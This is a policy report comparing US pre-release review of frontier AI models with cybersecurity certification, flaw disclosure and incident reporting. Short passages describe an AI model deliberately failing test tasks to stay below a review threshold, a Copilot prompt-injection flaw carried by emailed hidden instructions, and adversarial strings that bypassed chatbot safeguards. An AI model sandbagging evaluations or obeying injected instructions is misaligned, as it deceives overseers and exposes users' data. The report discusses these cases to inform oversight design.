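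Outside groups have tried to get the framework's text. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes how the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested it in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. A week later 28 organisations, ranging from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market R Street Institute and Americans for Prosperity, asked the president to publish it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some parts, but not the framework's standards, requirements and structure.

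In mid-September the government gave the nonprofit Protect Democracy 132 pages of records. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who saw them, wrote that they revealed the government's AI evaluation framework only "very partly" (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The government also agreed with Protect Democracy on a narrower request but then refused to release the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

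The most detailed public description of the withheld documents comes from an index that the government sent to Protect Democracy on October 30. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from a small news site, summarises it. The index lists 30 records, or 60 pages in all:

- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated July 31;
- a draft executive order from May, which the government offers as the record of its legal authority;
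- 28 messages to AI companies, dated June 25 to September 17, that name trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release.

The first message was sent the day before OpenAI's limited preview, so officials were approving partners five weeks before they finished the framework. They were still approving partners in mid-September, although the administration has announced no new restriction since GPT-5.6.

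The government's reasons for secrecy also seem to have changed. The order classified the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. In August a White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In October the government withheld the framework, citing the exemption for classified national security information, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of internal deliberations. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims. Public reports at the end of November still described no release.

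### Is this a licensing system?

The administration denies that it has created a licensing system, in which companies need permission before they sell a product. Under the order, a developer can ignore the framework without penalty. The controls on Anthropic came from a separate law that presidents of both parties have used. When Lutnick withdrew them, he cited a new evaluation of the risk of "diversion", meaning that the models would reach the wrong people (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision because the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

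In 2023, leading developers voluntarily promised the Biden administration that they would test their models before release. Lawyers at the firm Skadden see the new framework as a continuation of that approach, with more emphasis on national security (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*). But they warn that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

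Critics reply that a government request isn't really voluntary if the government has just shut down a competitor. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no single step amounted to licensing, but that the steps together did. OpenAI received its request two weeks after Commerce wrote to Anthropic, and it waited for approval before its broad launch. The Center leans left, but an author at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) had reached the same conclusion by June 26. In FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he added that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence.

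The evidence for this view is strong for June and July but weak for the months since. In June the government compelled one company to withdraw its models, and that example probably influenced another. Since August, outsiders have been unable to tell whether any developer has refused a request, or what happened if one did. A single case of a company declining a review and launching its model without trouble would support the administration's account.

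A company that applies for a licence can usually read the criteria, expect a decision by a certain date, and appeal a refusal. The public documents give AI developers none of these protections, so calling the testing "licensing" is too generous in this respect.

### Critics who want binding rules and critics who want none

People who agree that the government has created a licensing system still disagree about what to do next.

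The Center for American Progress wants Congress to replace the framework with binding rules. It accepts that the government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It worries most that the president could use a secret process to reward friends and punish enemies. The Defense Department was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic when Commerce imposed the controls. The think tank also imagines an administration naming one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the other's.

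De Mooy considers review before release reasonable in principle and proposes procedural limits. The government would describe the abilities that trigger a review, so that a developer could predict before training ends whether its model would need one. The review would have a time limit, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power. Officials would explain each decision in writing, and developers could appeal to another authority.

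OpenAI has also called for compulsory evaluations. One of its executives told Politico that no laboratory should decide on its own whether a model is safe, as Just Security notes. According to the article, this call deserves suspicion because large companies can afford to negotiate with officials and small ones usually can't. The article argues that the White House and the leading developers gain from a system in which they decide together who gets the best models. Binding rules would not necessarily fix this, since the largest companies might write those too.

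Opponents of regulation think the government should return to purely voluntary testing. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued in May, before the order, that CAISI's agreements already gave the government what it needed. The institute feared that officials with the power to block a model would demand political concessions, such as changes to the model's answers about federal policy. Others worry about foreign competition. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on releases could slow American companies and help Chinese ones sell their models abroad.

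The voluntary approach depends on developers cooperating even when a test goes badly. It worked tolerably while a bad result led to nothing worse than an uncomfortable discussion, but CAISI's agreements give it no way to stop a company from launching a model after finding a serious problem. Export controls can stop the company, but they cut off American hospitals and banks as well as foreign spies.

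Critics who support regulation and critics who oppose it both object to the secrecy, because neither group can tell how strict the framework is. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling".

### What to hide and what to publish

Cybersecurity specialists have argued about secrecy for much longer than AI testers have. Cryptographers generally follow a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883, that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. Keys are easy to change, but a secret design may be useless after a single leak. Publishing the design also lets outsiders find its mistakes. NIST chose the AES encryption standard through an open competition from 1997 to 2000, in which researchers around the world attacked one another's designs.

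The tasks are the part of a benchmark that most needs to stay secret, like the key in an encryption system. If they leak into training data, the scores become a poor measure of what a model can do. A hacking test may also contain real, unfixed security flaws and working attacks on them, and publishing those would show criminals how to exploit the flaws.

The case for hiding the threshold is weaker. A developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it, perhaps by making the model fail some tasks deliberately. But the order already lets officials share their assessments with developers, who have the strongest reason to cheat. Keeping the threshold from everyone else does little to prevent such cheating.

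Export controls are a precedent for publishing the threshold for review. For decades the government has published thresholds such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer chip, so that companies know when the rules apply, while keeping some of its own assessment methods secret. De Mooy suggests the same for AI. But hacking ability, unlike key length, has no agreed unit. The government could publish a threshold based on the computing power used in training, as the EU does, but a developer can make a model much better at hacking with a little extra training that hardly changes the total. A description of what a model can do might work better. For instance, the government could require a review of any model that can break into a fully updated web browser without human help.

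The table compares the main parts of the American process with the closest cybersecurity practice.

| Part of the process | Main reason to hide it | Main reason to publish it | Closest practice in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | Developers could train on them, and attackers could copy them | Outsiders could find errors | NIST publishes how it tests encryption products but can generate new inputs for each test |
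| Threshold | A developer could aim just below it | Developers could plan ahead | Export rules state key lengths and chip performance |
| Terms of access | They might reveal how the government guards the models | Small companies could see whether they get the same terms | Certification schemes publish their procedures |
| Trusted partners | Customer lists are confidential, and attackers might target the partners | Outsiders could spot favouritism | Microsoft gives security firms early notice of flaws, and publishes the criteria for joining |
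| Results | Details of a model's weaknesses would help attackers | Buyers could compare models | NIST lists products that pass its encryption tests, but companies rarely publish penetration test reports |

Secrecy is easier to justify for the test tasks and detailed results than for the terms of access, because an attacker would learn almost nothing from a time limit or a right of appeal.

The NSA's test probably contains mistakes, as public benchmarks do, and hiding the tasks prevents outsiders from correcting them. If a mistake makes models look weaker than they are, the government could clear a dangerous model. A mistake that makes them look stronger could delay a harmless model for a month, and its developer might never learn why.

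### The Dual_EC_DRBG affair

The NSA has influenced a civilian standard before, with bad results. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating random numbers. Computers need random numbers to make encryption keys, and anyone who can predict them can work out the keys. One of the four methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

The method uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, which the standard supplied. The generator keeps a secret number *s*, called its state. "Multiplying" a point by a number gives another point on the curve, and reversing this to find the number is practically impossible. In slightly simplified form, each step works like this:

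output = the *x*-coordinate of *s* × *Q*, without its first 16 bits

next state = the *x*-coordinate of *s* × *P*

An outsider who sees the output can't work out *s*. But whoever chose the points could have picked a secret number *d* first and set *P* = *d* × *Q*. That person can guess the 16 missing bits, which takes at most 65,536 tries, and so recover the point *s* × *Q*. Multiplying it by *d* gives:

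*d* × (*s* × *Q*) = *s* × (*d* × *Q*) = *s* × *P*

The *x*-coordinate of this point is the generator's next state, so the person can predict all of its later outputs. One or two more outputs show which guess was right.

Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson demonstrated this at a conference in 2007, but did not accuse anyone of knowing *d*. NIST kept the method in its standard, and vendors that wanted FIPS 140 validation for their products had to use the supplied points. Laboratories tested only whether a product followed the standard, so they could confirm that a product implemented it perfectly, including its back door.

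In September 2013 The New York Times reported, based on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the agency had deliberately weakened the standard. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG. It removed the method from a draft revision in 2014 and from the final version in 2015. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA had *d*, but the suspicion discredited the method. An outside committee that reviewed the affair advised NIST to hire more cryptographers so it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

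Executive Order 14409 gives NIST even less independence than it had in 2006, when it published the standard and could withdraw it. Under the order, the NSA's director makes the decision and NIST advises on the benchmark.

The comparison is imperfect because NIST published the whole Dual_EC_DRBG method, which is how researchers found the weakness within about a year. The NSA hid only where the points came from. The affair is therefore a better argument for making an agency with a stake in the outcome explain its choices, such as where it put the threshold, than for publishing every task.

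The possible harm also differs because companies built Dual_EC_DRBG into their products, where a back door could let the NSA read private messages. A bad benchmark leads to bad decisions about models but does not expose anyone's messages. Cryptographers could also publish the generator without weakening security, whereas publishing the tasks of a hacking test would ruin the test.

The NSA's motive is also less obvious this time. The agency breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, so it would have gained from a back door in a widely used standard. It could also gain from having a powerful hacking model a month before anyone else, so it might prefer a low threshold that covers more models. No public evidence suggests that it has set the threshold for this reason, but outsiders would find this hard to check.

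Skipjack, an NSA encryption method from the 1990s, is a closer parallel because the method itself was classified. In 1993 the government let five outside cryptographers examine it, and they reported no serious weakness. After the NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998, academic researchers soon broke a slightly shortened version but not the full one, so the five had apparently been right. The government could similarly invite outside experts with security clearances to check the AI benchmark. They could catch wrong answers and badly chosen tasks without making the benchmark public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for decisions about AI to rest on evidence that others can verify. The public would still have to trust the reviewers' conclusions, which many people refused to do in 1993.

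## Who carries out tests and who checks the testers

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA helps write the test for AI models and apparently applies it too. Cybersecurity certification usually divides this work among several organisations. A committee writes a standard, a laboratory tests a product against it, and an accreditation body checks the laboratory. A certification body, often a government agency, reviews the laboratory's report and issues a certificate. It may check the product again later, which is called surveillance, and can withdraw the certificate if the product no longer meets the standard.

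The company that makes a product usually chooses and pays the laboratory that tests it, so the laboratory has a reason to please the company. Accreditation and government review are meant to counteract this.

### A log server under Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, printers and smart cards. One certified product is Fortinet's FortiAnalyzer 7.2.9, which collects and analyses logs from a company's security equipment.

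The process starts with a "security target", in which the vendor names the exact version of the product and describes how it meets a set of security requirements. The vendor can choose the requirements itself or adopt a "protection profile", a shared set for one class of products. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Certified products* lists several Ricoh printers with a profile for printers, and FortiAnalyzer with only an assurance level, EAL4+.

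Assurance levels run from EAL1 to EAL7 and indicate how closely evaluators examine a product. At EAL4, they study the design and part of the source code, run their own tests and try to break in. A higher level means more scrutiny of the vendor's claims, but those claims may be modest. The plus sign in EAL4+ means that Fortinet added a requirement for procedures to receive reports of flaws and send customers the fixes.

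A laboratory approved by the Canadian government carries out the evaluation. The government's cyber centre then reviews the work, publishes a report and issues the certificate, which many other countries recognise. The certificate for FortiAnalyzer is dated June 30, 2025, and the centre added a later build of the software to the listing in February 2026. Under Common Criteria, a vendor can keep its certificate after minor changes if it explains how they affect security, and Fortinet presumably did this.

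For its national security systems, the United States accepts only evaluations against protection profiles. NIAP (2023), the American certification body, argues that profiles make testing faster, cheaper and more predictable. The profile for network devices comes with a separate document of evaluation activities, ND iTC's *Supporting Document* (2025), so laboratories have less freedom to choose their own tests. Companies, governments, laboratories and academics wrote the profile together. This gave it a lot of expertise to draw on, but it also meant that vendors helped set the requirements their own products are tested against.

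Estimates of the cost and time of a Common Criteria evaluation vary widely. TrustAtlas' *Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408)* reports that one costs $100,000 to more than $1 million and often takes 12 to 24 months. CCLab's *Common Criteria EAL4+* advertises an EAL4+ evaluation in four months, but CCLab is a laboratory with an interest in quoting a short time.

### An encryption library under FIPS 140

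FIPS 140 covers cryptographic modules, the parts of products that encrypt data and handle keys. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run the validation programme together. NIST also runs the body that accredits the testing laboratories.

OpenSSL is a free encryption library that many web servers use. Version 3.5, released in April 2025, added algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. An accredited laboratory, Lightship Security, tested version 3.5.4 and sent the results to the government programme that October (OpenSSL, 2025). The certificate followed in November 2026, about 19 months after the release of version 3.5, according to Hurst's *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (2026). The certificate covers version 3.5.9, so the developers had changed the code in the meantime.

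Much of the delay in such cases comes from waiting for a government reviewer. The *FIPS 140 MIP entry* from sec-certs, a project that tracks certificates, shows that the government's part of the process took at least 341 days for one Intel module. The module waited 250 days for a review to start, spent 50 days in review, and spent 41 days while the laboratory and the government resolved comments.

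The queue shrank from 244 modules in July 2026 (sec-certs, *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot*, 2026) to 182 on November 24 (NIST, *Modules In Process List*). Only 12 of the 174 modules displayed on the November list were still waiting for a review, and eight of those had waited less than a month. Lawlor (2025), Lightship's president, had reported that the programme aimed to have no queue by mid-2026, but it missed that target. He estimated that the programme had about 15 staff.

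In 2024 the programme dealt with its backlog partly by issuing interim certificates after what the laboratory atsec described as a less rigorous review. These certificates lasted two years instead of five.

NIST charges $16,000 to $19,000 to review a new module, depending on the security level. The laboratory and consultants cost much more. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that the whole process can easily cost more than $200,000 and takes 18 to 30 months.

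A certificate normally lasts five years. The programme then moves the module to a "historical" list, and federal agencies may use it only in existing systems. The programme moved all remaining certificates under the previous version of the standard to this list on September 21, 2026 (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*).

The slow process has also delayed better encryption. By December 2026, only 23 of the 854 validation records that Hurst collected covered either of the two main quantum-resistant algorithms. Agencies that must use validated modules had few with quantum-resistant encryption to choose from, although ordinary web browsers already used it.

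### FedRAMP and SOC 2

FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services. In the traditional process, a provider documents hundreds of security controls, an independent assessor tests them, and a federal agency sponsors the application. This has typically taken more than 18 months, according to the compliance company Secureframe. Because cloud services change constantly, FedRAMP has always required some monitoring after approval.

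FedRAMP began a redesign called 20x in 2025. Providers no longer need an agency to sponsor them. They now show that they meet "key security indicators", many of which software can check automatically. For example, a program can check every hour whether all administrator accounts require a second login step. Some companies in the first pilot won approval in as little as three months, Secureframe reports. But the quality of applications ranged from very high to "terribly confusing", according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*.

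*FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reported in November that the AI company Perplexity was the first to complete the full 20x process at Class C, roughly the old "moderate" level. Federal employees can therefore use its search service with more confidence that it protects their data. The certificate covers only the service's security, so employees still don't know how often its answers are wrong.

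FedRAMP has few people to check the testers. It had 28 employees in September 2025 after losing about 50, and its budget had fallen from $22 million to $11 million, according to Nextgov's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025). Automation may be the only way for such a small office to supervise many services.

SOC 2 is a type of audit whose results software companies often show their customers. An accounting firm examines a company's controls for security and, if the company wishes, for matters such as privacy. The company writes the description of its own system and chooses and pays the auditor. If it finds the auditor too strict, it can hire another the next year. No government agency reviews the audit, but state boards license accounting firms, and other accountants review samples of each firm's work every three years.

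### Does certification improve security?

The best evidence in favour of laboratory testing comes from NIST, which reported in the early 2000s that laboratories had found security flaws in about half of 164 cryptographic modules during testing. Vendors had to fix these flaws to get a certificate, so testing improved those products. NIST also reported documentation errors in nearly all of the modules, which shows that much of the work is about paperwork.

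Evidence about what happens after certification is weaker. The British government says that organisations with the controls in Cyber Essentials, its basic security scheme, make 92% fewer insurance claims, but careful organisations are more likely to join the scheme and might have made fewer claims anyway. The Czech sec-certs project matched Common Criteria certificates with a database of known flaws and found that some certification requirements correlated with fewer and less severe flaws, but this doesn't show that the requirements caused the difference either.

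Certificates can attract untrustworthy companies. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without one, for example because they sent spam or distributed unwanted software. Dishonest sites have more to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe's standards were too lenient to exclude them.

Certified products have also had serious flaws. In 2024 a French security laboratory showed how to extract secret keys from Infineon security chips, using a weakness that had gone undetected through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations over 14 years. *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (808bits, 2026) describes a security key whose certified version was weaker than the ordinary one because of the self-tests that FIPS 140 required. These cases show that laboratories miss flaws,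 but not how often, because laboratories rarely publish what they catch.

Another problem is that a certificate covers only one version of a product. *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code*, a post on Hurst's blog Unmitigated Risk, found no recorded public update after validation for 324 of 415 modules (78%). Not all 324 were necessarily vulnerable, since some were new and others may have needed no fix. A reader commented that the rules punish vendors for fixing bugs, because a change can require another validation.

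OpenSSL's records give a better idea of the risk. OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* lists 57 flaws that became known after the release of its 3.1.2 module, which is certified until March 2030. Six affected a FIPS module, one of them only in a later version. The other 51 lay outside the validated code, so users could fix them without changing it. For flaws in a module, OpenSSL suggests workarounds, such as not using one type of digital signature where an attacker might run programs in the same data centre.

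The strongest evidence on auditors chosen by their clients comes from pollution audits. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants in the control group hired their own auditors, as usual. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited cut pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment alone would achieve. But it suggests that SOC 2 has the wrong incentives, and that government review of laboratory reports is worth some delay.

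### What exists for AI

The main certificate for AI companies is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023. It covers a company's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures the company uses to run its AI work. An auditor reads the company's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to check whether the company follows its procedures. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

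ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that carry out audits for ISO/IEC 42001 certification. These certifiers need auditors who understand AI and must allow enough time for each audit. National accreditation bodies can use the standard to check the certifiers. This makes an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate more credible but does not change what it covers.

Suppose two companies both require staff to test every new model for hacking ability, record the result and get a manager's approval before release. One company's model solves 10% of the exercises and the other's solves 80%. Both companies can get the same certificate if they follow their procedures, because the standard sets no limit on the score. The auditor checks that somebody ran the test and a manager signed the form, but doesn't have to run the model.

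Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. In April 2026 it announced Mythos, a model whose hacking ability alarmed American officials. The certificate did not reflect this risk, but the auditor had not made a mistake, because the audit covers how a company manages its AI work and does not measure what its models can do. Good management may still reduce the risk indirectly, since a company with no testing procedure is less likely to notice that its model is dangerous.

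The international AI committee, SC 42, is also working on ISO/IEC 42119, a series of documents on testing AI systems, including red teaming. An accreditation body could eventually check whether a laboratory follows the methods they describe. Tests of dangerous capabilities currently have no equivalent of the accredited laboratories that test products against FIPS 140.

Government institutes and private evaluators do most of the outside testing of frontier models. The government institutes CAISI and UK AISI don't depend on developers for money, but they generally need a developer's permission to test a model before release, as do private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. The developer can decide which evaluator to invite, how long it has and whether it can test the model without safeguards. An evaluator that publishes harsh results may worry that it won't be invited back, even if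 it charges nothing.

| Scheme | Who tests or audits | Who checks them | Who pays for the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | Approved laboratories | Accreditation bodies and a national certification body | The vendor |
| FIPS 140 | Accredited laboratories | NIST and the Canadian cyber centre | The vendor |
| FedRAMP | Independent assessors, with automated checks | FedRAMP | The cloud provider |
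| SOC 2 | Accounting firms | State boards and other accountants | The audited company |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certification bodies | National accreditation bodies | The audited company |
| CAISI and UK AISI | Their own staff and other government experts | Ministers and legislators, but no accreditation body | Taxpayers |
| Private AI evaluators | Their own researchers | Nobody formally | Donors, developers or governments |

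A government could organize AI testing the way FIPS 140 testing is organized, by publishing the test method, accrediting several laboratories and reviewing their reports. This is harder for AI because parts of the tests are secret, and using more laboratories means more people could leak them. The government would also have to find qualified reviewers, who can earn much more at AI companies.

### When the model changes every few weeks

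Frequent updates are a bigger problem for AI than for most certified products. Z.ai released its last two GLM models 59 days apart. At that pace, a developer would release nearly ten models in the 19 months between OpenSSL 3.5's release and its certification. Companies also change a model's instructions, tools and safety filters without giving it a new name.

**Full recertification** is the simplest response. Suppose a developer updates its model every four weeks and each certificate takes four months, the fastest time that CCLab advertises for Common Criteria. The certificate for the January version would arrive in about May, when customers already had three or four newer versions. At ABI Research's estimate of $200,000 each, 13 certificates a year would cost $2.6 million. A frontier developer could easily pay that, but a small company might not be able to. The developer could instead hold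 back each version until it was certified, but this would delay every update, including safety fixes.

**Change-impact rules** match the amount of new testing to the size of the change. NIST uses such rules for FIPS 140. It charges $5,500 to review a larger update, $2,500 for each of several smaller types of change (including fixes for known flaws), and nothing for some minor changes. A software vendor can list the lines of code it changed and show that the rest is identical.

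This is much harder with an AI model. Further training can slightly change nearly all of a model's weights, and nobody can reliably tell from the new weights whether the model has become better at hacking. Even a small amount of training can make a model stop refusing harmful requests. Testers therefore have to measure the new model's behaviour, because the size of a change to the weights is a poor guide to its effect.

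For example, a rule could require a full evaluation if the score on a short hacking test rises by 5 percentage points. In the earlier example of a test with 200 questions and five runs, the standard error on the fixed set was 1.2 points. The standard error of the difference between two versions is √2 times that, or about 1.7 points, so a rise of 5 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The rule should compare each version with the last one that had a full evaluation. Otherwise a developer could release four updates that each add 3 points, for a total of 12, and never trigger the rule.

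Regulators have also tried approving changes in advance. Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that keeps learning after release doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the company described in the original one. The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar arrangement for AI in medical devices. This works best for a narrow product. The maker of software that detects lung tumours can describe the updates it expects and the accuracy it will maintain, whereas a frontier developer often can't predict what its next model will be able to do.

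**Continuous monitoring** is closest to FedRAMP 20x. An AI developer could run automated tests on every version, send the results to an outside body and report significant changes. Problems would be found in hours or days instead of months. The outside body would still need to run some tests itself, because the developer controls the system that produces the results. FedRAMP keeps a similar human check. From January 2027, providers must include every security indicator in a yearly independent assessment, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026).

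FedRAMP's automated checks mostly have clear answers, such as whether a database is encrypted. Automated tests of a model are less conclusive, and red teaming and uplift studies take too long to repeat for every version. Frequent testing also makes secret questions less effective, because a developer that receives a score every four weeks can gradually learn which kinds of training raise or lower it without ever seeing the questions.

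A mixed system is probably the most practical. The developer would run quick tests on every version, and an independent evaluator would do a full evaluation at least once or twice a year, or sooner if the quick tests showed a large change. The certificate would expire if the developer missed either.

Even then, withdrawing a certificate would only work well for models that a company runs on its own servers, because the company could switch customers back to the last certified version within hours. If it had published the weights, people could keep using their copies after the certificate was withdrawn.

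## How flaws and incidents are reported

Laboratories and auditors miss some flaws, and others appear only once people use a product. Cybersecurity therefore has procedures for reporting flaws, which are weaknesses someone could exploit, and separate procedures for reporting incidents, in which something has already gone wrong. AI developers and governments have borrowed from both. The procedures for flaws are more settled, but they are poorly suited to flaws in how a model behaves.

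### How a software flaw gets a number, a score and a fix

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program reports it privately to the software maker and sets a deadline, after which the researcher may publish the details even if no fix exists. This is a compromise between publishing at once, which would warn users but also show criminals how to attack them, and telling only the maker, who may ignore the report for years. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center, an American organisation that mediates between researchers and makers, allows 45.

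Most publicly known flaws get an identifier from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a list that the nonprofit MITRE runs with US government funding. The identifier lets a security scanner, a news report and a software maker's announcement refer to the same flaw.

The Heartbleed flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library went through this process in 2014. To check that a connection still worked, a computer could send a server a short message and ask for it back. The sender also stated the message's length, which OpenSSL did not verify. Someone could send a few letters, claim to have sent 64,000, and get back those letters followed by whatever came next in the server's memory, which could include passwords.

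A Google researcher reported the flaw to OpenSSL's developers on April 1. The Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently within days, so the flaw had two CVE numbers until one was dropped. On April 7 the developers released a fix that added the missing length check. A few companies had learned of the flaw early and protected their servers. Canada's tax agency was not among them, and an attacker took about 900 people's social insurance numbers from it.

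Security teams can't fix everything at once, so they often start with the flaws that score highest on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, the formula for a flaw that affects only the vulnerable program is:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

exploitability = 8.22 × *V* × *X* × *P* × *U*

score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

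*C*, *I* and *A* stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0, 0.22 or 0.56. Heartbleed leaked data but didn't let an attacker change anything or shut the server down, so *C* is 0.56 and the other two are 0. That gives an impact of 3.6. The other four numbers describe how easy the attack is. Heartbleed worked over the internet (0.85) and needed no special conditions (0.77), no account (0.85) and no mistake by the victim (0.85), which gives an exploitability of 3.9. The total is 7.5, or "high".

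Heartbleed scored only 5.0, or "medium", under the version of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) in use in 2014. Many security professionals thought that score was far too low. A CVSS score is a rough guide and doesn't account for how many people use the software.

### Permission to look for flaws

Researchers who probe other people's systems risk breaking the law. Since May 2022 the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. This policy doesn't stop private lawsuits or charges under state law, so many companies also promise not to sue researchers who follow their published rules.

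Penetration testers need more specific permission. Before they start, they and the client agree on written rules of engagement, which list the systems the testers may attack, the dates, the permitted methods, whom to call in an emergency and what to do with any private data they find. NIST's 2008 guide to security testing includes a template for these rules.

The client must also have the right to authorise the test. In 2019 police in Iowa arrested two testers who had entered a county courthouse at night. The state's courts had hired them, but the sheriff said the building belonged to the county and the state couldn't authorise a break-in. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

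### Which parts carry over to AI

Coordinated disclosure works well for many flaws in AI products. In 2025 the security firm Aim found that an attacker could extract a company's internal data from Microsoft's Copilot assistant by emailing hidden instructions to an employee. Aim reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft gave it a CVE number and a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, customers didn't have to install anything to get the fix.

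Harmful behaviour in the model itself is harder to handle than a flaw in ordinary code. Nobody can point to the weights that make a chatbot give bad medical advice, whereas OpenSSL's developers could find the lines of code that lacked a length check. The behaviour may also be rare. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose once in every 1,000 times it is asked a certain question. A company that asks the question 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. It would have to ask about 3,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once.

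Checking the fix takes just as much work. If the company retrains the model and gets 3,000 safe answers in a row, it can be fairly confident that the failure rate is now below one in 1,000, but only for that wording of the question.

AI models may share a weakness even when their developers share no code. In 2023 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere used freely available models to develop strings of text that got around safeguards. The same strings also worked on several companies' chatbots. The researchers warned the companies before publishing. The companies could block those particular strings, but no single patch could remove the underlying weakness from all the models.

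CVSS scores don't work for this kind of flaw either. A chatbot that explains how to make a weapon doesn't compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its own system, so *C*, *I* and *A* are all 0, which makes the score 0.

Developers have responded with their own schemes, which cover different flaws. Google's reward programme for AI flaws, launched in October 2025, pays researchers who make a product leak data or take unwanted actions. Google directs those who only get a model to produce bad content to the product's ordinary feedback form. OpenAI covered some of these content flaws in July 2025, when it offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that defeated its safeguards on ten questions about biology and chemistry. But participants had to apply and sign confidentiality agreements, so they had no set date after which they could publish their findings.

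Leading developers also share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Its slides for a May 2026 NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (NIST, 2026), list three subjects: exploitable flaws, threats to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Such sharing could help with weaknesses common to several models. Outside researchers have no equivalent channel. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed one in 2025, with a standard report form, legal protection for researchers, and a centre that would send each report to every affected developer.

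### Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws

The US government's newest reporting channel is for flaws in ordinary software, many of which AI models can now find. On July 14, 2026, the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 had called for. Its members under the order include the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, according to the law firm Steptoe. They are supposed to confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first, and coordinate scanning so that organisations don't duplicate work.

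Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that officials had not said which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes. These details matter because a collection of unfixed flaws would be valuable to any attacker who stole it. Some people may also hesitate to hand over flaws they find because the NSA also uses software flaws to break into foreign computers.

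Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Gold Eagle* that the White House had promised to "receive and patch" flaws at unprecedented speed. Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts found such promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to fix first. That would be useful because AI can find flaws faster than many companies can test and install the fixes.

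### When the AI system is the source of the incident

NIST's staff divided AI incidents into two categories at the May workshop. In the first, someone attacks an AI system, for example by stealing the model or tampering with its training data. In the second, an AI system causes harm because someone misuses it or it malfunctions. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) calls the AI the "object" of the first kind of incident and the "subject" of the second. NIST planned separate guidance for each category.

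Some cases are hard to classify, such as when a criminal uses AI to write better phishing emails, or to run a whole attack, against a company that has no AI. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, asked what guidance would suit such a company, since its security staff have to deal with an ordinary intrusion.

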